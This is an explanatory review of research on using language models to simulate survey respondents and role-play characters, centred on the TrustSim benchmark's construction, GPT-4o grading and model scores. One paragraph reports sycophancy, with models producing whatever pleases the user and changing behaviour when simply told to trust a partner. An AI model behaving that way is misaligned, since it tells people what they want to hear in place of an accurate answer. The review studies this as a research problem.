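# Measuring and improving the reliability of social simulations run with language models

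## What a simulated person is and what it means for one to be reliable

Language models are programs that continue text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on them. Since about 2022, some social scientists have used them as stand-ins for people. The researcher writes a description of a person, asks the model to answer as that person would, and analyses the answers much as if they came from a survey or a laboratory. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper in favour of the method, defines such a simulation as the use of language modelling to generate "accurate and verifiable" data that can be used in place of data from human research subjects. Both standards are hard to meet, and most of the dispute about the method is over whether anyone has met them.

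### From a persona to a study

One character in TrustSim, a set of 740 written test cases that Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) published in *Social Science Meets LLMs*, is a shy high school pupil in an international class. His English is weak, every lesson is in English, and he doesn't dare ask questions for fear of exposing his shortcomings. This description is the persona. The researcher places it in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before any question. A scenario adds the situation, which here is that he is falling further and further behind. The researcher then asks the agent a question. A self-report question asks the agent to describe itself, usually by yes or no or on a rating scale. Here it asks whether he would seek help and join study groups or cope alone. An open-ended question lets the agent answer in its own words, and here it asks what he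 would do to adapt and improve.

The model uses all this text to compute a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The persona affects the answer only by changing these probabilities. Because the choice of word is partly random, a second run may produce a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word. A model that answers under a persona in this way is a simulated agent.

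Suppose the answer is that he would speak to the teacher after class and set up a study group. This is fluent, sensible advice, but it is wrong for this boy, because the expected answer in the TrustSim item is that he avoids asking for help while his troubles grow. Catching such errors means grading every answer, and when there are thousands, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the answer with grading instructions and returns a verdict. The judge's mistakes then become part of the result.

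A study needs many such answers from many personas. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used a method that much later work follows. For each of thousands of participants in American surveys, they turned the person's recorded age, race, gender, income, ideology and party into a short first-person backstory, then had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, complete the text. One backstory ended at the start of a list of four words describing Democrats, which the model filled in. They called the resulting group a silicon sample. Counting its answers gives a response distribution, the share of the group that chooses each option.

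The logic fits in one line. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The researcher takes P(B), the mix of people, from a representative survey, so it does not matter that some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others. The model supplies P(V | B), how each kind of person votes. If an electorate is half rural and half urban, and 70% of rural agents and 40% of urban agents choose candidate X, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55%, and the simulation predicts that X wins. If the true rural figure is 55%, X gets 47.5% and loses, even though the researcher used the correct mix of people.

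Experiments follow the same procedure, except that some agents receive one version of a text and some another, and the researcher compares the average answers. Large numbers of answers are easy to generate, but in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, Lin (2025) warns against treating 1,000 outputs of one model as 1,000 independent participants. The outputs all come from a single system, so a standard formula gives a margin of error that is far too small.

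### What researchers want from simulated people

The least ambitious use is the pilot study. A researcher runs a planned experiment on simulated agents to find confusing instructions, guess the direction of an effect and choose among designs, then repeats the chosen design with people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from substitution. A researcher using substitution shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then relies on simulated answers alone in a related one. Errors are more serious in substitution because they put false findings into the literature, whereas a bad pilot wastes some time. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in another.

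Many buyers and some scholars nevertheless hope to substitute simulated people for real ones. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) lists replacing hard-to-recruit participants among the current uses of synthetic respondents, and notes that several companies now sell access to them. Political campaigns are interested in simulating whole groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) describes simulated focus groups with hundreds or even thousands of members.

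Practice partners are another kind of simulated person. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 51 students and clinicians to spend half an hour either practising with a simulated woman who has incurable lung cancer or reading about the same skills. Raters who did not know which training each person had received scored their communication from 0 to 1, and the practice group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group. The trial compared practice plus feedback with reading, so it does not show how lifelike the patient had to be.

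Lifelike pupils have already proved hard to simulate. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), fifteen trainee teachers tried to draw out the thinking of "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8, and some complained that he talked too much and was too smart. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for this problem, in which a model trained to be broadly capable cannot temporarily unlearn a subject such as fractions.

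A simulated patient used for practice can be useful without resembling the average patient, but a simulated survey respondent that misses the average is useless. No single test can therefore show that a model is reliable for every use. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must establish the properties of a simulated survey sample for the particular procedure and purpose, and cannot infer them from the model's general ability.

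### Reliability and validity

"Reliable" has a narrower meaning in psychological measurement than in everyday speech, where it means roughly "trustworthy". A measure is reliable if it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if evidence supports the meaning that people attach to the reading. Lin illustrates the difference with thermometers. A thermometer whose readings for a single healthy person vary between 95°F and 103°F is no use for detecting a fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but we learn very little about the water from it.

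Low reliability limits validity. The observed correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 cannot show a correlation above about 0.63. But even a perfectly repeatable measure may be worthless. Scores may be, in Lin's words, "reproducible yet invalid", for instance when a model was trained on text that over-represents majority opinions and its answers are skewed towards them on every run.

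Repeatability is unusually easy to get from language models, which repeat their answers almost perfectly at temperature zero because the researcher has switched the randomness off. But the same models' answers can change erratically when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. Lin reports an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. People are somewhere between these extremes. On one well-validated personality questionnaire, scores taken eight weeks apart correlate at 0.76 to 0.84, so an agent that never varies is more consistent than the person it is supposed to represent.

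### Four senses of "reliable"

Papers on simulated people use the word in at least four senses, and they come apart in practice.

Persona consistency is agreement between an agent's answers and its persona. For example, an agent that is given the persona of a shy pupil but organises a study group lacks this consistency. Huang and colleagues call persona consistency "general consistency".

Internal consistency is agreement among an agent's own answers, whether or not they fit the persona. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, give the example of a simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. (Psychometricians use the same term for something narrower, the tendency of the items on one scale to correlate.)

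Retest consistency means giving the same answer when the same question comes round again. A simulated user who states two different ages fails.

Fidelity is agreement between simulated answers and those of real people, and it is the only one of the four that can't be checked without human data. A simulation may match the average answer of a group, the spread of answers within it, or the answers of particular individuals. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 studies and finds that most checked averages and fewer checked the spread, which was typically narrower than among people. Even a simulation that matched survey answers perfectly could still mispredict behavior, since people do not always do what they tell pollsters they will.

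Reliability in one sense guarantees little about reliability in another, as an invented example shows. The persona is a retired nurse in a small town who is wary of new taxes, and the question is whether she supports a petrol tax to pay for buses. Suppose of 100 real people who fit this description, 62 oppose the tax and 38 support it. A researcher runs 100 agents with this persona, asks each for a yes or no, then asks it to describe how the nurse would vote, and later repeats the exercise.

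| What the 100 agents do | Persona consistency | Internal consistency | Retest consistency | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oppose the tax and would vote against it, on every run | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Each opposes it with probability 0.62, drawn afresh on every run, and would vote accordingly | fail for about 38 | pass | fail | pass |
| All oppose the tax but would vote for it, on every run | fail | fail | pass | fail |
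| All support the tax and would vote for it, on every run | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The agents in the top row score perfectly on every measure except resemblance to actual voters. In the second row, the distribution of responses matches that of actual voters, but only about 53 of the 100 agents give the same answer twice (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). A judge who expects tax-wary people to oppose taxes will also mark the 38 supporters as errors, even though including them is what makes the group realistic. A researcher who pushes persona consistency towards 100% may therefore reduce fidelity.

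Real data show a pattern close to the top row. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 agents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. The attributes in the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in the participants' answers. The same attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation among agents run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 times as much with GPT-5-mini, equal to 62% and 47% of the total human variation. Differences between repeated runs amounted to only 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained. The agents' answers correlated with the estimated typical answer for their profile at 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real participants' answers. The agents'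 answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the participants they were based on.

A real person's answer is a noisy measure of their attitude, which could make people look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès tested this by assuming human reliability as low as 0.5, and the gap remained. Both models are small and date from 2025, and the ratios may well differ in newer models. Still, the direction agrees with Smith's (2026) finding in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of a Pew Research Center report, that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

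### Five difficulties

Anthis and colleagues sort the known problems with simulations into five kinds: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. They think all five are tractable, but *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) still cites them as unresolved.

The unanimous nurses show a lack of diversity. Anthis and colleagues illustrate this problem with a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20, receive that many points, and gain 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.

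Bias, in this list, means systematic inaccuracy about particular social groups rather than prejudice, its usual meaning. About 90% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies are men, so a model trained to avoid stereotypes is biased in this sense if it simulates equal numbers of men and women. A simulation that makes most American pharmacists men is also biased, because 60% are now women. Accuracy can also vary from group to group. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

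Sycophancy, the tendency to produce whatever pleases the user, comes largely from how developers make chatbots. They start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. This makes it worse at simulating people who are sulky, sceptical or truant. In a game about trusting a stranger with money, GPT-4 was more trusting than people are, and simply telling it to trust the other player changed its behaviour, though it would not have changed a person's. A model playing a shy pupil has the same problem, because it defaults to what Yuan and colleagues call uniformly cooperative "good student" behaviour. One proposed remedy is further fine-tuning on examples of how people really answer.

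Alienness is harder to detect. A model may reach humanlike answers through a process no human uses, and the resemblance then fails under closer inspection. In the personality studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, models reproduced the broad patterns but were inaccurate on individual questions, and their traits correlated with one another much more strongly than human traits do. Suchecki and Florès found a similar problem with attitudes. Human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and simulated answers along about five, as if a few simple rules had generated them.

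Researchers have mostly tested how well agents simulate people on famous surveys and well-studied populations, where human answers exist and may have been in the model's training text. These tests don't establish that the agents generalise to new questions and neglected groups, where simulation would be most valuable but nobody has human answers to compare it with. The best available check is to have the model predict the results of studies that have not yet been run. Anthis and colleagues urge researchers to register such predictions publicly before collecting the human data, alongside forecasts by human experts. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this.

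## How the TrustSim benchmark builds and scores its scenarios

Huang and colleagues built TrustSim without the human answers that most tests of simulated people need for comparison. Each of its 740 items contains a persona, two questions and a note of the answer that the item's writers expected. The researchers put the questions to 14 language models and had GPT-4o compare the replies with the notes. A model's score is how often GPT-4o judged that it gave the expected answer. Whether a high score shows that a model would be a good stand-in for people depends on how the writers decided what to expect and how well GPT-4o applies their notes.

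### From earlier papers to 740 items

Huang and colleagues started from 29 papers in which language models played voters, patients, stock traders, US senators, pupils and other characters. They took ten disciplines from these papers: psychology, sociology, economics, political science, history and linguistics (counted as one), communication studies, organisational behaviour, ethics and moral psychology, educational studies, and law. Each discipline has roughly the same number of items.

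Eight PhD students then drew up characters and scenarios with the help of language models. Their main rule was that the persona should change the answer. If a model would give much the same answer without a persona, a correct answer is little evidence that it can play one.

The students wrote the items by hand, drawing on books and papers in social science, and GPT-4o reworded them for clarity. Four of the students reviewed each item to check that the character was distinctive, the two questions belonged together and the expected answer was reasonable. A corrupt judge, for example, counts as distinctive, but a just judge does not because people assume that judges are just. All four had to agree on the expected answer. Reviewers skipped any item they could not verify, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

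The rule that the persona must change the answer favours vivid characters, such as corrupt judges, who are rare in a representative sample of the public. Suchecki and Florès found that, for most people, a short description leaves most answers open. A high TrustSim score is evidence that a model can play a vivid character, which is a different skill from playing an ordinary survey respondent. Huang and colleagues do not report how many items a model passes with no persona, which would also be useful to know.

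The students built the personas around seven kinds of attribute: characteristic (meaning personality), knowledge, culture, value, time, capability and social status. The example for knowledge is a fifth-grader with no special interest in mathematics, who should not be able to solve calculus problems. The example for time is a child during China's Cultural Revolution, who should not expect to go to school. The example for social status is a rich man, who would never pocket $100 he found on the ground.

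Hardly anyone would dispute the fifth-grader example, and a historian could confirm or correct the claim about schooling. But the rich man example rests on a general claim about how wealthy people behave, which only data on wealthy people could settle.

### The shy pupil, part by part

Every item has six parts, one of which holds both questions. This is the item about the shy pupil, paraphrased:

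| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A high school pupil in an international class knows little English, and all his lessons are in English. He is afraid that questions would expose his weaknesses, so he understands less and less. |
| System prompt | The same description, addressed to the model as "you", without the last clause about understanding less and less. |
| Questions | Self-report: when his studies go badly, would he seek help and join study groups, or cope alone even if the results are poor? Open-ended: when university feels unfamiliar and his studies go badly, what would he do to adapt and improve? |
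| Evaluation trait | Academic difficulty caused by trouble adapting to a new culture. |
| Explanation | Because he does not know the city or the university's culture, he might feel inferior or shy and choose not to seek help, which makes his problems worse. |
| Dimension | Educational studies. |

The explanation is the answer key. The judge sees it and the agent does not.

Huang and colleagues chose this item to illustrate the dataset, but it has several faults. The pupil is at high school in the persona but at university in the open-ended question and the key. The self-report question offers a choice between two courses of action, although the paper says such questions can be answered yes or no. According to the key, he "might" feel shy and choose not to seek help, but the judge has to treat this possibility as the right answer.

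The wording of the open-ended question may matter more. It asks what he would do to adapt and improve, which assumes he does something, but in the answer key he avoids help and declines further. An agent that takes the question literally will list some measures. If he would carry them out alone, such as by learning vocabulary at night, the judge has to decide whether they match the key. One example can't show how common such faults are, but neither GPT-4o's editing nor the human review removed this one.

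### Two answers and two verdicts

The paired questions let Huang and colleagues compare what they call an agent's "thoughts" with its "behaviors". The term "behaviors" overstates what is measured, since the open-ended question only asks the agent to describe what the character would do.

GPT-4o grades each reply using the persona, the scenario, the question and the answer key. It is instructed to grade as strictly as possible and to analyse the reply before returning a verdict of satisfied or not satisfied. A reply passes if most of it fits the answer key. GPT-4o also scores open-ended replies from 1 to 5, where 1 is unsatisfactory, 3 is satisfactory and 5 is outstanding, which requires a complete match with the key.

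TrustSim measures persona consistency with the satisfaction rate, which Huang and colleagues define as the share of items on which both answers fit the persona. However, they report separate rates for self-report and open-ended questions, so the published figures do not follow the definition. They measure internal consistency with the inconsistency rate, the share of items on which only one answer fits.

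GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had satisfaction rates of 55.4% on self-report questions and 63.5% on open-ended ones. Over 740 items that is about 410 passes and 470 passes. These totals alone don't fix the inconsistency rate, which depends on how far the passes fall on the same items. If p and q are the two satisfaction rates and b is the share of items on which both answers pass, then

inconsistency rate = p + q − 2b.

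The table shows the two extremes and the case in which the two answers are independent, meaning that passing one question doesn't change the chance of passing the other.

| Number of items | Greatest overlap | Independent answers | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers pass | 410 | 260 | 140 |
| Only the self-report answer passes | 0 | 150 | 270 |
| Only the open-ended answer passes | 60 | 210 | 330 |
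| Both answers fail | 270 | 120 | 0 |
| Inconsistency rate | 8% | 49% | 81% |

An item counts as consistent when both answers fail, so a model that ignored every persona and always replied as a sensible, helpful assistant could fail all 740 items and have an inconsistency rate of zero. The inconsistency rate is lowest in the first column, where the agent also most often gets the character wrong in both answers.

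This affects the published results. Huang and colleagues put GPT-3.5-turbo's inconsistency rate at around 30% or more. At exactly 30%, the model would pass both questions on about 44% of items and fail both on about 26%, so more than a third of its "consistent" items would be ones it failed both times. Under the paper's own definition, its satisfaction rate would be that 44%, well below either published figure.

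The inconsistency rate adds little information about strong models, because their high satisfaction rates largely account for their low inconsistency. A model that passes 94% of the questions of each type fails too few to be inconsistent on more than 12% of items.

The rate can also miss contradictions between an agent's two answers, because GPT-4o compares each answer only with the key. Suppose the pupil says he would join a study group and then, asked what he would do, describes leaving school for good. If GPT-4o fails both answers, the item counts as consistent. The judge's errors can also make the agent look inconsistent. If GPT-4o got one verdict in ten wrong at random, an agent that deserved to pass every question would appear inconsistent on 18% of items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

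### Where the expected answers come from

The answer key records what the students expected pupils, judges or stockbrokers to say. Huang and colleagues did not put their questions to real people in these roles, and for most items there is nothing to check the key against.

The scenario about the rich man and the $100 is an exception, because a field experiment comes close to it. For *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Each semi-transparent envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a card that only the grandson could turn into money. The rich households returned 76.7% of the envelopes that held banknotes,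 and the poor households returned 27.8%.

The students were therefore right about the tendency, even though some early psychological studies had suggested that richer people behave less generously. But they wrote the example as a certainty, and 21 of the 90 rich households that received cash (23%) did not send it on. Some of these households may not have bothered, since rich households also failed to return 14.4% of the envelopes whose contents were useless to them, and the difference between the two rates could be chance. Keeping a stranger's letter also differs somewhat from picking up a lost banknote. Even so, a realistic simulation of 90 rich households would include some that never return the envelope, and a judge with a key like this one would mark each of them as an error. The invented nurses illustrated the same conflict between persona consistency and fidelity.

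The same problem arises with a New York stockbroker in 1928, whom the students expected to be wholly optimistic. One model's broker was exhilarated by the market but uneasy about people buying shares with borrowed money. GPT-4o scored the reply 3 out of 5, partly because GPT-4o attributed the unease to modern hindsight. But a broker could have had that worry in 1928, though it may have been unusual.

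Unanimous review offers limited protection against such keys. The reviewers came from the same group of eight students as the writers, and they judged whether an answer they had already been shown was reasonable. Accepting a plausible answer is easier than arriving at it independently. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge the use of personal information in dialogue, describes a stricter procedure. Annotators decided how much each fact about a user should influence the reply without seeing the designers' decisions. In another check, annotators examined 100 replies that were supposed to contain a particular error and flagged 12, which the designers then revised. TrustSim's reviewers could have answered each question before seeing the key, and any disagreement would have shown which items have more than one reasonable answer.

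Each TrustSim item also consists of a single question and reply. Such items take little compute to run and are easy to compare, but they cannot show whether an agent that starts in character later drifts out of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes lose their personas in long interactions.

TrustSim largely avoids a common weakness of role-play tests, many of which use famous fictional characters, because most of its personas have no name for a model to remember. A model may play Harry Potter well because it remembers the books. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced such characters' names with a placeholder and left the rest of the description unchanged. The effect was modest. On a Chinese benchmark scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by about 0.02, and a large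 Llama model's did not fall.

### GPT-4o as editor, candidate and examiner

GPT-4o reworded TrustSim's items and graded the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. Items in its own phrasing may be easier for it to follow, and models acting as judges sometimes favour text from their own model family. Any advantage was not enough to put GPT-4o first, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher. But it could still have moved GPT-4o up a few places.

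Huang and colleagues used a single judge. Having other models grade the same replies could show whether the scores depend on that choice. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, which studied what happens when a user asks a model to carry out a task as, say, a cardiologist. Their main judge was from the same family as one of the models under test, so they took 200 pairs of that model's answers, with and without the persona, and had three judges from other companies score them as well. All four judges rated the finished work as more complete with the persona. Their scores differed on whether the persona helped the model stick to its earlier commitments over a conversation. On a five-point scale, the Qwen and Gemini judges' scores rose by 0.11 and 0.12 with the persona, while the GPT and Claude judges' scores fell by 0.45 and 0.40.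 With a single judge, the choice of judge would have determined whether the study reported an improvement or a decline.

The paper also reports no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ratings of the replies, although the benchmark's reviewers checked the answer key.

One of the paper's examples suggests why that matters. The persona is a 50-year-old psychologist who believes he is cleverer than his colleagues and dismisses their ideas, and the question is how he handles differing opinions. In the reply from Mistral-7B, a small model, he says that he finds criticism hard to accept, that his views are usually the most valid and that he tends to dismiss other people's, but that he tries to keep an open mind. GPT-4o gave this reply the lowest score, 1, with the explanation that the psychologist came across as curious, diplomatic and eager to understand other perspectives. The explanation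 does not mention the dismissive half of the reply. Failing the reply is defensible, because the ending is out of character. A human rater might well have given it a 2 or a 3.

### How well language models judge role-play

Several groups have tested LLMs as judges of role-play since TrustSim appeared, and their results vary widely with the judging task.

Some of the least flattering results for language models as judges come from *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a judge must at least be able to tell who is speaking. The test gives a model a remark by a known character and a reply by an unknown one, and asks it to identify the second speaker, usually from four candidates with similar profiles. The 28,565 cases come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge. Most models were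 right 40–60% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty human participants averaged 90.8%. In one case, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the measured tone seemed more like hers.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller on ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues began with more than 110,000 cases and discarded every one in which a strong model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident of the right answer. They then drew the human participants' questions from cases that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered confidently but wrongly. They consider this choice conservative, since people might have done better on a random sample. But both steps select for mistakes that models make, and selecting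 for human mistakes would similarly lower people's scores. The task is also quite different from TrustSim's, where the judge knows who the character is and what he should say.

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives judge models a personality profile and a reply, and asks them to score how well the two match. The easy set compares the true match with the same reply paired with the opposite profile, such as low agreeableness instead of high. GPT-5.4 scored the true match higher 97% of the time. In the hard set, the true match has to outscore two near misses, such as an extravert's reply paired with an agreeable person's profile. GPT-5.4 managed this for 44.6% of groups, or 46.6% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 33% for random ranking. The judges often gave high scores to plausible replies that did not fit the profile, and results shifted when the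 researchers replaced a 5-point scale with a 7-point one.

The result may look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, a friendly extravert's reply may also suit an agreeable person, although Li and colleagues validated their items with a human study. Second, this strict measure counts ties as failures, and a five-point scale produces many ties. Li and colleagues propose a method that asks separately about the character's goal, attitude to the other person and style, and uses the model's internal probabilities as scores. With a much weaker model, the method reached 68.2% on the strict measure. When ties get half credit, it led GPT-5.4 by only 80.9% to 79.1%, so most of its advantage on the strict measure probably comes from having fewer ties.

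Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o itself in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. Three annotators compared pairs of replies in the same role-play dialogue, settling disagreements by majority vote, and each model had to pick the reply they preferred. GPT-4o matched their choice 69.1% of the time overall and 66.9% of the time on role consistency, compared with 50% for guessing. The newer GPT-5 did no better, at 67.6% overall. The published percentages imply only about 71 pairs for role consistency, so GPT-4o's figure there has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A small model that Ding and colleagues trained on human rankings of role-play replies reached 88.3% overall, which suggests that human preferences about such replies are consistent enough for a model to learn.

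The most encouraging evidence comes from judges with explicit criteria. Ji and colleagues broke each assessment into a checklist of yes-or-no questions for the judge. Three people then applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of answers, making 2,443 judgments without knowing which answers were written with a persona. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa between the judge and each person was between 0.77 and 0.83 on whether the reply embodied the persona, but between 0.06 and 0.51 on whether the style stayed the same over a conversation. Over all criteria, the judge agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another, with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.70 compared with 0.62 between the people.

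*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports a similar split for simulated patients in medical examinations. Human raters and a judge scored 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and even the human raters showed almost no agreement with one another. GPT-4o-mini and human evaluators agreed moderately on the examination's checklist over 67 dialogues, with an intraclass correlation of 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.85 without the stations where the student also had to interpret documents.

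TrustSim's grading falls somewhere between these cases. GPT-4o is given the persona and a written key, as the judges in the checklist studies were, which should make obvious failures easy to catch. But it gives one verdict on the whole reply, whereas Ji and colleagues asked many small questions, and mixed replies like the psychologist's leave it plenty of discretion.

The 1-to-5 scores are less trustworthy than the verdicts. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge and a human annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, scored 50 dialogue items on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 64% of the time and came within one point of each other 94% of the time. Random differences of this size mostly cancel out over hundreds of items, but a consistent preference for one model's style does not. Such a preference could affect comparisons between models because TrustSim's average scores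 for all 14 models lie between 3.77 and 4.36.

Such biases can change the order of a ranking. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of models that tell interactive stories. The two agreed more about the best models than about those in the middle. Among the middle models, people rated Doubao, Gemini and Qwen well above the LLM judges' scores and GLM-5 below them. The paper recommends using LLM judges for coarse screening and treating comparisons between middling models as provisional. By that standard, TrustSim's finding that GPT-3.5-turbo trails the leaders by 30 points or more is probably reliable, but its ordering of models a few points apart is provisional.

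Checking TrustSim's grades against human judgment would not take much work. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) describes a similar check on 40 conversations between nursing students and a simulated patient. Eight nursing experts rated the conversations, three per conversation, and four current models from different developers rated the same conversations without seeing the experts' scores. If three people similarly graded a few hundred TrustSim replies drawn evenly from the 14 models, they could estimate how often GPT-4o's grades are wrong and whether it makes more mistakes when grading some models than others.

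## TrustSim results for fourteen models and ten disciplines

Ten of the fourteen models gave the expected answer more than 80% of the time on both kinds of question. Those are good scores for models this old (all fourteen date from 2024 or earlier), but we can infer little from them about current models. The scores do show which differences between models a test of this size can detect, and whether generally better models are also better at simulating people.

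### Scores by model

The rating column in the table shows the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o gave each model's open-ended replies. The next two columns show satisfaction rates. The last column shows the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for general quality, as Huang and colleagues report it.

| Model | Rating | Self-report (%) | Open-ended (%) | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
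| Gemini-1.5-pro | 4.36 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 1304 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.36 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 1206 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.30 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 1248 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 4.25 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 1268 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 81.0 | 83.3 | 1338 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 4.24 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 1264 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.16 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 1314 |
| Claude-3-opus | 4.15 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 1248 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4.14 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 1187 |
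| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.11 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 1182 |
| GLM-4 | 4.08 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 1207 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 3.88 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 1251 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.83 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 1072 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.77 | 55.4 | 63.5 | 1107 |

Meta's two large open-weight Llama models are the only ones above 93% on both kinds of question. On self-report questions they lead the next model by about five points, which is more than chance would explain. On open-ended questions Gemini-1.5-pro is only one or two points behind them, and the order of the three could easily change with a different set of questions.

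Ratings and satisfaction rates do not always agree, even though both grade the same open-ended replies. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash have the same average rating, 4.24, but GPT-4o passed 83.3% of the items and Gemini-1.5-flash 91.1%. Llama-3.1-8B has a slightly lower rating than Qwen-2.5-72B but a satisfaction rate five points higher. Perhaps GPT-4o's replies included both more failures and more outstanding answers. But the judge gives its verdict and its score in response to separate prompts, so the two need not match. Whether one mid-table model simulates people better than another therefore depends on the measure.

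The inconsistency rate is about 30% or higher for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Mistral models (Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B). If it is exactly 30%, Mixtral passed both questions on about 55% of items and Mistral-7B on about 50%. Both figures are much lower than the published satisfaction rates, which count each question separately. Llama-3.1-70B fails so rarely that it must have passed both questions on at least 88% of items. The gap between the best and weakest models is therefore wider than in the published rates if only items passed on both questions count.

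Huang and colleagues also report that most open-weight (downloadable) models did better on self-report questions, while most proprietary models did better on open-ended ones. Eleven of the fourteen models fit this pattern, but only three, all proprietary, have a difference large enough to distinguish from chance when each model is considered alone: GPT-3.5-turbo (8 points), Gemini-1.5-pro and Claude-3.5-sonnet (about 4 points each). The open-weight models that fit the pattern do so by less than three points each.

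### Ten disciplines with about 74 items each

The average rating over all fourteen models is lowest in organisational behaviour, at 4.03, and highest in sociology, at 4.22. The other eight disciplines lie between 4.06 (law) and 4.20 (psychology). The range is too small to conclude that the models understand sociology better than organisational behaviour.

With 740 items in ten disciplines of similar size, each discipline has about 74. If a model passes 80% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

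1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 74) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 percentage points either way. A model that scores 80% in law could plausibly have scored anything from 71% to 89% on another 74 law items of the same sort. When two models are compared within a discipline, both scores are uncertain, and the margin on the difference grows by a factor of √2 to about 13 points. The same margin applies to one model's scores in two disciplines.

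Over all 740 items the margin for a single model at 80% shrinks to 2.9 points, and the margin on a difference between two such models is about 4. The data therefore support some comparisons and not others:

- Llama-3.1-70B's overall lead of about 11 to 13 points over GPT-4o is real, as far as sampling error goes.
- GPT-4o-mini's lead of 2.5 points over GPT-4o on self-report questions could be chance.
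- Within one discipline, a gap of 30 points between a strong and a weak model is meaningful, but a gap of 10 points is not.

A paired analysis could compare models somewhat more precisely, because all the models answered the same items. It uses only the items on which two models got different verdicts, so it needs results for each item, and the paper gives only totals. The margins, however, don't account for errors by the judge or faults in the answer key. With 140 combinations of model and discipline, about seven should also fall outside their margins by chance.

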